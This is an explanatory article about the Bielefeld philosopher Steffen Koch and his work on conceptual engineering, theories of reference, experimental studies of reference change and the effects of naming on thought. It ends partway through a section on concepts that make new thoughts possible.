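# Steffen Koch: philosopher of language and conceptual engineering at Bielefeld University

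## Koch's career, his collaborators and the ideas he works with

Steffen Koch is a German philosopher at Bielefeld University who studies how words get and change their meanings, and whether people can deliberately improve their concepts. Philosophers call such deliberate improvement "conceptual engineering". Of thirty entries under his name on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their writings, more than twenty concern conceptual engineering and one concerns AI.

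Koch's 2025 article *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which developers train on large bodies of text to predict the next piece of text. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors had described LLMs as "stochastic parrots", and other sceptics had argued that text from such systems only looks like language, because nothing ties its words to the things they stand for. Whether the sceptics are right depends on what it takes for a word to stand for a thing. This is an old problem in the philosophy of language, and it led Koch to the subject. He answered that the sceptics had taken a demanding and disputed account for granted, and that on a more plausible one the names in an LLM's text do refer. He followed the article with a reply to a critic.

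### Career

According to the CV on his Bielefeld University staff page, *Dr. Steffen Koch*, Koch studied for a BA in philosophy and history at Humboldt University Berlin from 2009 to 2013. He spent the following year in Scotland, taking an MLitt on the joint programme of the universities of St Andrews and Stirling, then returned to Humboldt for an MA, which he finished in 2016. He then taught two seminars at the University of Cologne, one on epistemic justification (what makes a belief reasonable to hold) and the other, in summer 2018, on Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, which Koch's later argument about LLMs draws on.

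From 2018 to 2021 Koch wrote his doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum, where he was also a research associate in an Emmy Noether group, a type of group funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG) and led by an early-career researcher. The group studied experimental philosophy and the "method of cases", which means testing a philosophical theory against judgements about imagined situations. Experimental philosophers ask lay people about the same situations and count the answers, and the results have led some of them to doubt that such judgements are good evidence for anything. Koch surveyed the replies to this doubt in a paper with Joachim Horvath. One popular reply is that professional philosophers judge cases better than other people do, but they concluded, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, that the available data do not support it.

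Koch continued his experimental work. He and Alex Wiegmann tested lay people's judgements about words whose reference shifts from one kind of thing to another, and he was part of a team that compared everyday concepts of race across cultures. But his dissertation, *In Defense of Conceptual Engineering*, was theoretical. It collects five papers that explain the practice and answer objections to it.

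Koch moved to Bielefeld in 2021 as a research associate and became an *Akademischer Rat* there in 2023. The university still listed him in that post in July 2026, so he very likely holds it now. The title, literally "academic councillor", is a German civil service title for a university post below the rank of professor. Koch translates it as "assistant professor" on his PhilPeople profile. Since October 2024 he has also led a DFG project, "The Philosophy of Linguistic Interventions", on deliberate attempts to change how people speak. He took two years' leave from teaching to lead it, starting in the winter semester of 2024/25, so the leave should end around September 2026. He is also writing a book on what linguistic interventions do, according to the page of his research group, *Theoretical Philosophy*.

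### Collaborators

Koch has collaborated most often with Manuel Gustavo Isaac, who took his doctorate in the history and philosophy of science in Paris and later helped to found the Conceptual Engineering Network. They edited a special issue of the journal *Inquiry* that went online in 2022, with contributors including David Chalmers, Amie Thomasson and Edouard Machery. Their introduction, *Foundational issues in conceptual engineering* (Isaac and Koch 2022), traces the idea for the issue to a few drinks at the closing party of a New York University conference in September 2018. Also in 2022, Isaac and Koch wrote *Conceptual Engineering: A Road Map to Practice* with Ryan Nefdt, a paper on the forms a conceptual engineering project can take.

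Isaac also ran an online seminar on the subject with Kevin Scharp, an American philosopher who works on truth and paradox. In May 2022, Koch and Jakob Ohlhorst, then in Vienna, gave a talk there, *The Mind-Expanding Powers of Conceptual Engineering*, on whether new concepts could let people think thoughts they currently can't. They published a paper on that question in *Noûs* in 2025. Isaac, Koch and Scharp (2025) edited the seminar's lectures into three volumes, *New Perspectives on Conceptual Engineering*. The first is on foundations, the second on other parts of philosophy, and the third on practical cases outside philosophy.

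Koch edited *Methods in Analytic Philosophy* (2025) with Joachim Horvath, his co-author from the Bochum years, and Michael Titelbaum. The book is a primer with short chapters on topics ranging from formal methods and thought experiments to analytic feminism. Koch wrote the chapter on conceptual engineering.

At Bielefeld his closest colleague is Christian Nimtz, who holds the chair of theoretical philosophy. Nimtz's project page, Bielefeld University's *Research / Forschung*, describes their joint work on what a philosophical methodology is. On their account, each project has an aim, a method and a concern, which is the further purpose for which someone pursues it. A methodology is a type of project, defined by the types of aim, method and concern it combines. Nimtz and Koch want to use this scheme to describe how philosophy changes, and in particular whether conceptual engineering is likely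 to change how philosophers work. They have organised workshops together since Koch's time in Bochum. One, in September 2025, was on "open texture", which a word has when there is no fact about whether it applies to some new case, such as whether "sandwich" applies to a burrito.

Nimtz has also worked since about 2016 on what he calls paradigm terms. These are predicates that apply to whatever stands in the right relation to certain actual samples, as "one metre long" once applied to anything of the same length as a metal bar in Paris. Koch draws on this idea to extend his argument about LLMs from names to words like "water".

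### What a conceptual engineer does

*Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023) opens with the example of a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. She could be making a claim about the concept of war that people already have, or about war itself, whatever anyone's concept of it. Or she could be proposing that people adopt a concept of war that differs from the present one, in which case she is doing conceptual engineering.

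The readings are open to different objections. Suppose a survey found that most English speakers would refuse to call any cyberattack a war. That would be a problem for a philosopher who meant to describe their concept, but it would hardly matter to one who meant to replace it. Critics of the replacement would have to argue that the new concept is a bad one to have, perhaps because it would make armed retaliation too easy to justify.

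In that paper, Koch and his co-authors use "conceptual engineering" narrowly, to mean revising definitions already in use. Elsewhere, Koch uses it more broadly, to mean assessing, improving, replacing or introducing concepts and word meanings, rather than only describing existing ones. Astronomers did this in 2006 when they redefined "planet". Isaac and Koch give two examples from philosophy. Sally Haslanger developed categories of race and gender to serve feminist and anti-racist theory, and Scharp proposed replacing the ordinary concept of truth because he thinks it is inconsistent and that this inconsistency causes the paradoxes about truth.

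The *Road Map* sorts the choices in such a project into processes, targets and goals, and methods. The process is what the engineer does with the concept. In the special issue, Chalmers distinguishes between repairing an old concept and building a new one, and between keeping the old word and introducing another. The philosopher in the cyberattack example could widen the meaning of "war", or leave it alone and coin a term for hostile acts between states that involve no physical force. If she keeps the word, her concept takes over the place "war" already has in law and politics. But this causes confusion, since people using the old and new senses may quarrel without disagreeing about any fact.

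The target is what a conceptual engineer tries to change, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Herman Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) shaped the debate, holds that it is primarily a word's intension, a function that gives the things the word applies to for each way the world might be. Others think the target is psychological structures. Koch argued in a 2020 paper that neither account is complete. The goals of conceptual engineering vary at least as much. Thomasson lists several situations that call for repair: a concept may lead to paradox, it may fail to serve its purpose, that purpose may be harmful, or people may need the concept for a new purpose.

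The topic of methods covers how to find out what is wrong with a concept and how to design a better one. Catarina Dutilh Novaes recommends studying a concept's history to learn what purposes it has served. James Andow would use experiments, even to settle the standards for judging a concept.

According to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive, a choice about any of these elements constrains the possibilities for the others. For example, a lawyer who needs "war" to cover cyberattacks in a single insurance contract can simply write that definition into the contract, but a written definition is at most a first step toward changing what the English word means.

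### Reference

How much more that person would have to do depends on what gives a word its meaning. Koch's work concentrates on one part of meaning, reference, the relation between an expression and the thing, kind or property it stands for. The name "Barack Obama", for example, refers to a certain man. Koch compares reference to glue between signs and the world, and points out that without it nobody could make true or false claims about anything.

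An obvious explanation of why the name "Obama" refers to Obama is that speakers know things about him. Most people have seen him on television and read about him, and what they have learned is true of him and nobody else. On the description theory of reference, which philosophers usually trace to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, this information is the meaning of the name, and the name refers to whoever the information fits. Koch, following Kripke, states the theory more exactly. People who know how to use a proper name *N* connect it with a description *D*, and *N* refers to the only thing that fits *D*, or the thing that fits it best. On this theory, a speaker can use a name to refer only if she knows something that sets its bearer apart from everyone else.

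Kripke attacked this consequence with the argument from ignorance and error, which Koch illustrates with his own example. Martha has lived for years with an isolated community in the South Pacific and has never heard of Obama. Then a conspiracy theorist tells her that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now repeat this claim, or ask whether it is true, whether Obama is still alive, or what he has done. When she does, she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

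Martha's description of Obama is "a person not born in the United States", which fits several billion people but not him. This is a problem for the definition because, if the description determined the reference, her word would refer to many strangers or to nobody, and her question about whether Obama is still alive would not be about him.

Koch does not treat this as a final refutation. Defenders of the description theory have answered by changing the kind of description they rely on. They might credit Martha with the description "the man my informant was calling Barack Obama", which does fit only Obama. But this description works only because the informant's word already referred to Obama, and the link between the two speakers is what needs explaining.

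Kripke's alternative, the causal theory of reference, begins with that link and has two steps. First, someone fixes the reference of the name, usually in the presence of the bearer, as when parents name a baby, though a speaker can also stipulate that a name refers to whatever satisfies a certain description. Then other people hear the name from those who already use it, and they refer to the same bearer provided that they intend to use the name as those speakers did. Philosophers call this second step reference-borrowing. Obama's family gave him his name and used it in front of other people, who used it in front of others, until Martha heard it from the conspiracy theorist. She doesn't need to know who the earlier speakers were. Kripke's own example is a speaker who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman and can't tell him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, but still refers to Feynman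 when he uses the name.

The condition about intention excludes cases where someone takes a name he has heard and gives it to something new. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, a causal chain runs from the emperor to the pet's name, but the owner has started a new practice, and his word refers to the aardvark. Kripke admitted that his account was a sketch, and he left it rather open what the intention has to consist in. The answer matters for whether a machine that may have no intentions can use names to refer.

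The causal theory is a form of semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Some of those facts are physical, such as the chemical make-up of the stuff that people call "water". Others concern the people around the speaker, and the view that these matter too is called social externalism. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1975. He wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell the two trees apart and the rest relied on them. In 1979 Tyler Burge imagined a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so the patient is wrong, and he accepts his doctor's correction. If he had grown up among people who also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, the same words would have expressed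 a different belief, possibly a true one, even if his body and private history had been exactly the same.

This is a problem for conceptual engineers. A philosopher who announces that "war" now covers cyberattacks can immediately change her own usage, but her announcement doesn't change the word's history or how other people use it. If externalists are right, that history and other people's usage help determine what "war" refers to, even when she says it.

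## Can speakers change what their words refer to?

Koch's dissertation is largely a response to the worry that, if externalism is true, nobody can change a word's meaning on purpose. According to its summary on PhilPeople, one chapter deals with this worry and another with what conceptual engineers are trying to change. A further chapter replies to Max Deutsch, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong who thinks conceptual engineers have no idea how to make that change.

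### The externalist challenge

Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, sets the worry out as an argument:

1. Semantic externalism is true of many words, including those that conceptual engineers typically want to change.
2. If externalism is true of a word, then it is not within our control to change the word's meaning.
3. If it is not within our control to change a word's meaning, then conceptual engineering is not applicable to that word.
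4. So conceptual engineering is not applicable to many words, including those that its practitioners typically want to change.

Koch deliberately leaves "not applicable" vague. It could mean that the project is impossible, or only that it is a poor way to do philosophy. The second premise rests on the causal theory. If "water" refers to water because of how people introduced the word long ago and what the stuff they were looking at is made of, then changing its reference would seem to require changing the past or the chemistry of water.

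Conceptual engineers could avoid the problem by denying that externalism applies to the words they worry about, such as "truth", "belief" and "woman", since Kripke and Putnam argued for it mainly with names and words like "gold". Koch doesn't think this is safe. Putnam thought his view covered "pencil" and "bottle", Haslanger extends it to social categories, and Hilary Kornblith holds that knowledge is a natural kind, much as gold is.

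Cappelen responds differently. He accepts that meaning change is mostly inscrutable and beyond anyone's control, but says that philosophers should keep trying, just as people develop theories of justice without a recipe for making society just. Koch answers that lacking a recipe is different from knowing that there can't be one. A theory of justice can guide reform before anyone has worked out the steps, but it is hard to see how it could do so if nobody could ever act on it. He adds that John Rawls limited his ideal of justice to what is politically practicable. Cappelen could still say that it is worthwhile in itself to find out which concepts would be better. But most conceptual engineers want people to use the better concepts, some of them to bring about social change.

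Koch's own solution is to deny that externalism takes away control. To explain what control is, he borrows a distinction from the epistemologist William Alston. Someone has immediate control over an outcome if a single uninterrupted action of hers is likely enough to produce it, as when she types a letter. She has long-range control if it would take a series of actions over time, as with losing weight. Koch adds that groups can control outcomes that individuals can't. An electorate controls the result of an election even though no single voter does, and its control is immediate because each voter only has to mark a ballot. Groups can also have long-range control. Enough people acting over many years could meet the world's climate goals, though no action as simple as voting would be enough.

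Control over reference can be individual or collective, and either immediate or long-range. Koch thinks speakers have collective long-range control, meaning that if enough members of a community take certain actions over a long enough period, a word's reference will probably change. He allows that speakers may sometimes have more control, but he doesn't expect it in most cases.

### How use could move reference

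To defend this claim, Koch needs a theory on which what people do with a word can change what it refers to. Kripke's picture makes this difficult, as Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 with the example of "Madagascar". The name once referred to a part of the African mainland and now refers to the island, yet supposedly nobody ever meant to break with earlier usage. If intending to use a name as earlier speakers did is enough to preserve its reference, "Madagascar" should still refer to the mainland. Kripke saw the problem and suggested that a present intention to refer to a given thing might override the older intention to follow earlier usage, but he left the details for later work.

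Evans agreed with Kripke that reference depends on causes, but he thought Kripke had picked the wrong ones. On his theory, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that a speaker associates with it, even if much of that information is false. Martha can still refer to Obama because the one false thing she has heard about him traces back to him. "Madagascar" came to refer to the island as people gathered information from the island and lost what they had from the mainland.

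Michael Devitt proposed a similar theory in 1981, in which a name refers to the object that grounds the thoughts that dispose a speaker to use it. Grounding comes in degrees. If one object grounds the thoughts to degree *k* and another grounds them to degree 1 − *k*, the speaker refers partially to each, in those proportions. In a later book, Evans described the middle of a change in reference differently. He wrote that when people unknowingly swap one thing for another, the name at first still refers to the old one. Once information from the two is mixed, the name refers to nothing. It refers to the new thing only when practically all the information from the old one has gone, which may take a very long time.

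Koch uses Putnam's Twin Earth to turn this into a model of deliberate change. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Suppose that settlers from Earth discover the difference and agree that XYZ is not water, but decide to make "water" refer to it anyway. Scientists publish observations of XYZ under the name "water", doctors tell patients to drink more "water", and parents warn their children about deep "water". Over the years, XYZ becomes the source of most of what the settlers associate with the word, and the reference switches. One settler could hardly change the reference alone, since even her information depends on what others tell her. A unanimous vote wouldn't change it overnight either, because everyone's information would still come from the same sources as before.

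The model is hard to apply to some of the cases that matter most to conceptual engineers. Haslanger proposed using "woman" for, roughly, female human beings who are oppressed on the basis of their sex. If nearly all women are oppressed in this way, the old and new meanings apply to nearly the same people, so speakers have no new set of samples to move the word to. Koch connects this with the "qua problem", a known difficulty that arises because any sample belongs to many kinds. An echidna is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so pointing at one doesn't settle which kind a word stands for. Devitt and Kim Sterelny suggest that the descriptions speakers associate with the word settle it. If so, people could make "woman" stand for a social kind by coming to associate it with a social position. Koch adopts this suggestion but doesn't claim to have solved the problem, so his case for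 control is less secure for words like "woman" than for "water".

### Asking people about Twin Earth

Evans and Devitt relied on their own judgements about cases where a word seems to have switched reference. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann (2022) tested whether other people share those judgements. They ran one experiment on "water" and one on "salt", each with 200 native English speakers who were recruited online and had passed all the attention checks.

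In pilot studies, some people called a statement true just because the speaker believed it, so the experimenters began with a short training. In one exercise, Laura tells a friend that tomatoes are on special offer, not having noticed that the offer has just ended. The right answer is that her statement is false. About a quarter of participants failed the training and did not continue.

The rest read about a group who arrive on Twin Earth in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says, "There is water in the pond." Participants judged whether this was true or false. Some then read that the group lived there for forty years, drinking XYZ, cooking with it and calling it "water", without learning of the difference. Others read that the group fell asleep on arrival and woke forty years later. In both versions, Mary then repeats her statement at the same pond. Koch and Wiegmann counted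 participants as reporting a change of reference if they called the first statement false and the second true. The "salt" experiment had the same design, with a white crystal in a cave.

| Share of participants | Group uses the word for 40 years | Group sleeps for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| "Water": true on arrival | 16% | 13% |
| "Water": true 40 years later | 40% | 11% |
| "Water": false at first, then true | 32% | 2% |
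| "Salt": true on arrival | 19% | 12% |
| "Salt": true 40 years later | 53% | 16% |
| "Salt": false at first, then true | 47% | 9% |

The sleeping group shows that forty years of using the word for something new, rather than the passage of time alone, changed people's answers. This is a problem for Kripke's picture, at least as he stated it, because nobody in the story intends to use "water" or "salt" in a new way.

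Still, most participants in both experiments did not report a change. Koch and Wiegmann reply that Evans's theory does not predict a complete switch after forty years, since the settlers would still remember water and salt from Earth. In a follow-up on "salt", 45% of participants reported a change. The experimenters asked those who had called the statement false both times whether it would ever become true if people lived there much longer, and 28% said it would. Including them, Koch and Wiegmann calculate that 61% of the answers fit Evans and Devitt, and 39% fit Kripke.

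They call this evidence provisional, and that seems right, because a theory that fits both "it has changed" and "it will change eventually" is hard to refute with a survey. Participants also could not answer that Mary's second statement was neither true nor false, which it may be if Evans is right that a word in the middle of a switch refers to nothing.

Some philosophers have tried to defend the causal theory against Evans's cases. Wulfemeyer (2017), in *Reference-Shifting on a Causal-Historical Account*, agrees that Kripke's version fails but offers another that also relies on causal history. Michaelson, in *The Vagaries of Reference*, treats each utterance of a name as an event and points out that some features of events become clear only in retrospect. So even if the survey answers count against Kripke's account, another causal theory might fit them.

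Another result bears on the dispute with Deutsch. When the experimenters asked directly what Mary's word referred to when she arrived, about half the participants chose XYZ, or both XYZ and H2O, although over 80% had called her statement false. Koch and Wiegmann suspect that some of them reported what Mary meant to pick out, the liquid in front of her (speaker's reference), rather than what the word itself stood for (semantic reference).

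### What is there to change?

A conceptual engineer may want to change more than what a word refers to. In *Engineering what?* (2020), Koch imagines a marine biologist, Amy, whose community calls whales "fish". This is correct in their language, because the word refers to whales as well as to cod and herring. Amy thinks it would be better if the word did not refer to whales.

According to the view Koch calls semanticism, which Cappelen holds, her task is to change what "fish" means. If she does this without changing how people talk, they will go on calling whales "fish" and won't notice that what they say is now false. According to psychologism, which Edouard Machery holds, her task is to change how people classify animals, what they infer about them and when they use the word. If she does this but the meaning of "fish" stays the same, everyone will wrongly say that whales are not fish. Both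 outcomes are possible if externalism is true, because a word can then refer to something other than what most speakers think it refers to.

Koch therefore proposes the Dual Content View, on which a concept has both cognitive and referential content. For Amy's neighbours, the cognitive content of the concept of fish consists of the mental states that dispose them to use the word, such as the belief that fish have fins, or a mental picture of a herring. The referential content is the kind whose members are the main cause of those states. People can share one content without sharing the other. A farmer and someone who has only seen cows on television both have a concept that refers to cows, though the farmer's beliefs about them are much more accurate. And if one person learned exactly the same facts about blue whales as another learned about Greenland whales, they could have the same beliefs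 about different animals.

On this view Amy has to work on both contents. She can teach people that whales breathe air and suckle their young, which changes what they believe. She also has to get them to use "fish" only for cod, herring and the like, so that whales gradually stop being a source of what people associate with the word. Once this has happened in most of the community, or in a suitable part of it, the public meaning of "fish" changes too.

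The example also shows that the view needs more work, because causes alone don't settle which kind "fish" refers to. Cod and herring belong to the biologist's kind, but they also belong to the kind "finned sea animals", which includes whales. So the qua problem returns. Koch also concedes that his account has difficulty with some abstract concepts and with concepts of things that don't exist. This could be a serious limitation if the concept of truth, which Scharp wants to replace, is one of them.

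Another common worry is that Amy would be changing the subject. If "fish" no longer refers to what it did, her new claims about fish may not answer anyone's old questions. Koch notes that she could keep one content while revising the other, which would preserve some continuity. But he isn't much troubled by the worry, and in another chapter of his dissertation he argues that a theory of conceptual engineering doesn't need the notion of a topic.

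### Deutsch's dilemma

Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, is an externalist and agrees that words change their reference, as "meat" did when it stopped meaning food in general. But he doubts that anyone knows how to make this happen. If he tells you that for the next minute he will use "dog" to mean cats, you will rightly take his remark that dogs purr to be about cats. But he has only changed his speaker's reference. The English word still refers to dogs, even during that minute, and it would still do so if he published the new definition and won loyal followers. Nobody can say how many speakers have to adopt a new use, how often, or for how long, before the word's reference changes.

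A philosopher could avoid the problem by coining a technical term or giving an old word an additional technical sense. Deutsch agrees that this works, but philosophers have always done it, and he thinks it brings little beyond convenience. He therefore argues that conceptual engineers face a dilemma, because they want either to revise existing meanings, which they don't know how to do, or to introduce new ones, which is trivial.

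Deutsch also denies that externalism is the root of the problem. Suppose a name referred to whatever fits the description most of its users associate with it. A large group could decide to use "Einstein" to mean the inventor of the atomic bomb and still fail to change what the name means. The problem arises on any theory that requires more than speakers' intentions to fix a word's reference, so giving up externalism would not be enough to solve it.

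Koch replied in the same journal that year. He argued that getting a group, such as the researchers in a field, to mean something new by an old word is neither infeasible nor trivial, and that Deutsch had overlooked this project. Researchers need to understand one another, and some ways of using a key term are better for their work than others. Pinder (2019), in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, had already defended an account of conceptual engineering based on speaker-meaning, and noted that on this account it is often easy in practice.

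Koch agreed with Deutsch that some conceptual engineers want more than this and that they won't get it by announcing a new meaning. His advice to them, which follows from Evans and Devitt's views, is to use the word as if it already had the new meaning and persuade as many people as possible to do the same. He argued that people who reject those views can take this advice too, because hardly anyone denies that a word's meaning would eventually change if enough people used it differently for long enough.

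Deutsch had anticipated this answer. He wrote that even if Evans is right, nobody can know in advance that such a campaign will work, since people who try to use a word for one kind of thing may keep applying it to another by mistake. Koch responded that careers, marriages, peace treaties and climate policies have no guarantee of success either, and that Deutsch needs to give a reason to think conceptual engineering is different.

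Deutsch could point out that a government trying to cut carbon emissions can measure them as it goes along, whereas we have no comparable measure of what a word refers to. In the Twin Earth experiments, a whole community had used "water" for XYZ for forty years, and English speakers still disagreed about whether Mary's statement had become true. A conceptual engineer may therefore be unable to tell whether she has changed a word's meaning, though this doesn't make it unreasonable to try.

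They also disagree about whether there is anything to fix. Deutsch thinks words like "knowledge" and "woman" work well, since we can use them to talk about knowledge and women. Koch's reply is more convincing here. Scharp can agree that "true" works well in ordinary conversation, because his complaint is about paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is false". Haslanger's reasons for revising "woman" are political, and would stand even if the word referred to its present category without trouble.

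In *Still the same dilemma for conceptual engineers* (2021), Deutsch argued that Koch had not adequately defended the usual reasons for conceptual engineering and that revising existing meanings remained either infeasible or trivial. The two agree that a stipulation can't change a word's semantic reference by itself, and that externalism allows reference to change. They still disagree about whether a rough account of how reference changes is enough to make deliberate attempts to change it worthwhile.

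Koch returned to the implementation problem in a 2024 paper. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, he argues against critics who say that conceptual engineers have to solve the problem before they start. This is consistent with his earlier argument against Cappelen, since a project may be worth starting before its steps are known, even if a project known to be impossible is not. In *The Practical Implementation Challenge*, Henne rejects Deutsch's dilemma on pragmatist grounds but thinks the practical problem of getting people to take up a new meaning remains.

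## What a change of words can do to thought

Conceptual engineers usually want a linguistic intervention to do more than get most speakers to adopt a new word or meaning. They hope for better theories or a fairer society, and a change of words can bring these about only by changing how people think. Koch and Nimtz organised a workshop on this problem in July 2024. Its announcement, Bielefeld University's *Linguistic Interventions* (2024), distinguishes the feasibility of an intervention, which Koch and Deutsch had argued about, from its efficacy. An intervention has efficacy if the new way of speaking reliably affects what people do when they aren't communicating, such as which inferences they draw.

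Deutsch has a point when he says that new terms bring little besides convenience. People can think about very soft blue sofas with yellow dots, and recognise one, without having a word for them. It isn't obvious why "postpartum depression" should be different.

### The argument from nameability

Koch and Lupyan (2024), in *What is conceptual engineering good for?*, answer that having a name for something helps people to classify things correctly. Gary Lupyan is a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Their argument has three premises:

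1. For many groups of people and many categories, it would be valuable, and not only for communication, if the group judged more accurately what belongs to the category.
2. People judge this more accurately when the features that are diagnostic of the category become more nameable for them.
3. Conceptual engineering can make such features more nameable.

It follows that conceptual engineering can have value beyond communication.

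Accuracy has two parts, sensitivity and specificity. A doctor's sensitivity to postpartum depression is the probability that she diagnoses it in a patient who has it, and her specificity is the probability that she doesn't diagnose it in a patient who lacks it. She needs both, since she could get perfect sensitivity by diagnosing everyone. A feature *F* is diagnostic of a category *C* to the extent that it is more common inside *C* than outside it, which Koch and Lupyan express as the ratio P(*F* | *C*) / P(*F* | not *C*). They count a category as diagnostic of itself, so naming postpartum depression is one way to help doctors spot it.

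Nameability is how easily people can adequately describe something. Psychologists measure it by how much people agree on what to call the thing, or by how many words they need to describe it. The two measures are correlated.

The main evidence for the second premise is a 2020 experiment by Zettersten and Lupyan, reported in *Finding categories through words*. They used an online survey (N = 134,727) to choose one set of colours that people name consistently (80–85% agreement) and another that people name inconsistently (6–10%). They made sure the colours in each set were equally easy to tell apart. Participants then learned to sort plates of several colours into invented categories, where a single colour always identified the category. Participants learned faster and made fewer mistakes with colours like red and brown than with colours like lavender and olive. Zettersten and Lupyan found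 the same effect with shapes.

Zettersten and colleagues later compared 90 adults with 97 children aged four to six, in *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023). The advantage of the nameable colours was 1.06 standard deviations for the adults and 0.57 for the children by the end of training. Children who knew more words for the hard-to-name colours also did better with those colours. This is what we would expect if names help, but these children may also be quicker learners in general.

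Koch and Lupyan argue against the suggestion that people do better with red because they see more of it. They say that low-saturation colours dominate both natural and urban scenes and tend to be harder to name. They also cite studies closer to what a conceptual engineer does, in which teaching people a new label changed how they sorted things.

The gap between colours and categories like misogyny is larger. Koch and Lupyan agree that studies of abstract categories would help, but they expect the effect to be larger there, because people can see red without having a word for it and may be unable to identify misogyny without language. They may be right, but the experimenters had decided in advance which answers were correct, whereas people who argue about whether a remark is misogynistic often disagree about what should count, and sharing a word doesn't settle that disagreement.

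The third premise is easier to accept. The term "sexual harassment" lets people describe in two words what used to take a long explanation, and as it spreads, people agree more on what to call it. Koch and Lupyan therefore think Deutsch is right that new terms are convenient but underestimates the effects of convenience, even on communication. In a study by Rissman and colleagues, one player had to give a clue to get a partner to choose three particular words from a grid of nine. For "airplane", "tractor" and "boat", English speakers could say "vehicle". Mandarin has a word for motor vehicles and another for boats, but none that covers both, and Mandarin speakers did worse even though they could combine the two words.

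Making a category easier to notice can also do harm. Koch and Lupyan point out that naming an oppressed group that had no label may make its members easier to target.

### Why keep the old word?

Although names are useful, Koch (2023) argues in *How words matter* that conceptual engineers often shouldn't coin a new one instead of changing the meaning of an existing word, because of two biases in how people learn and understand words.

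People tend to hear nouns as standing for kinds, which are stable categories whose members have a lot in common. Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told children aged five and seven either that Rose eats carrots whenever she can or that she is a "carrot-eater". Those who heard the noun thought her habit would be more persistent. The noun was new to them, so they can't have been relying on what they already knew about carrot-eaters.

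People also tend to assume that an unfamiliar word stands for something they have no word for yet, a tendency psychologists call mutual exclusivity. In a 1981 study, children played with a doll, a dog and an object they didn't recognise. When someone asked for "the zoob", children as young as 22 months tended to choose the unfamiliar object. In a similar experiment with university students, every participant did so.

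Koch applies both findings to a proposal by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who want "belief" to cover information outside the head as long as a person can easily and reliably get at it. On this view, someone might believe that the Globe Theatre is near Southwark Bridge station just because she can look it up on her phone. They think this wider category is closer to a natural kind than beliefs stored in the brain are. Koch calls its members "alliefs", and asks what would happen if people used that word and kept "belief" for what is in the brain. The noun "belief" would still encourage people to treat the narrower category as a kind. They would also tend to assume that alliefs are not beliefs, when in fact every belief is an allief. Dropping "belief" would solve only the first problem, because people would remember the old word while learning the new one. Widening the meaning of "belief" avoids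 both problems.

Koch generalises this to any case in which the old category has a name, the new one doesn't, the two overlap considerably, and people would do better to treat the new one as a kind. He thinks the redefinition of "planet" and the extension of "health" to mental health are good candidates. He presents this as one reason among others. It is weaker in a small group of experts, because people can set mutual exclusivity aside once someone explains how the words are related. Confusion between the old and new senses is a reason against revising a word. Koch and Lupyan note that revision may at first make people agree less on what to call things, which on their account harms thought as well as conversation.

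### Do nouns bring essences back?

The finding about nouns seems to be a problem for Haslanger, who wants to undermine the idea that women share a natural essence. Ritchie, in *Essentializing Language and the Prospects for Ameliorative Projects*, argues that keeping the noun "woman" works against this aim. Calling someone "a blonde" suggests more than that she has blonde hair, and it makes sense to say that George is conservative but not *a* conservative. When Ellen Markman and a colleague asked students to compare "John is liberal" with "John is a liberal", most thought the second was stronger, and one described the noun as "like a name tag". Ritchie concludes that even people who had accepted Haslanger's definition would return to essentialist thinking once they used "woman" in ordinary conversation.

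Koch (2024), in *Ameliorative projects, psychological essentialism, and the power of nouns*, replies that "essentialism" covers two assumptions. The first is that a category is a kind, whose members share many properties. The second is that it has an essence, a hidden property that causes these similarities. Koch argues that nouns encourage the first assumption, but that there is no good evidence that they encourage the second.

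Koch relies on two studies. Noyes and Keil had people read about an invented group, the Vawns. Some read generalisations about biology, such as "Vawns have freckles on their feet", and others about culture, such as "Vawns believe the sun is their god". Compared with statements about individuals, both kinds made people more inclined to see Vawns as basically alike. But only the biological ones made them more inclined to think that something inside Vawns causes their appearance and behaviour, or that a Vawn can never stop being one. Hoicka and colleagues used picture books about "Zarpies", who love to eat flowers. Readers expected a new Zarpie to love flowers too, but the books did not lead them to expect this of a Zarpie child who had grown up among other people.

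According to Koch, Haslanger can welcome the assumption about kinds, because she wants people to see that women have something important in common and that its basis is social.

This is a good defence of Haslanger, but the evidence about nouns is weaker than Koch's conclusion suggests. Both studies varied the sentences around the noun, whereas Ritchie contrasts nouns with adjectives. Koch himself says that more studies are needed. He also accepts that common generalisations with biological content, such as "men are often taller than women", may hinder reformers, though he blames this on people who mistake correlation for causation.

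Ritchie had already considered the distinction between kinds and essences, and she points out that anti-essentialists have attacked both assumptions. Uma Narayan objects to treating the problems of privileged women as the problems of all women, and Judith Butler denies that gender is a stable identity. Koch accepts that his argument has exceptions, such as some views on which a person's gender identity determines their gender, but there seem to be more than he discusses. Still, Ritchie advises reformers to distinguish harmful from harmless essentialising, and doesn't recommend getting rid of nouns altogether, so she and Koch disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

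### Thoughts nobody could think before

In *Heavy-duty conceptual engineering*, Koch and Ohlhorst (2024) make the much bolder claim that a new concept can make new thoughts possible. Most new concepts don't do this. If someone defines a "lesk" as a large desk, her readers can now think about lesks, but they could already think about large desks.

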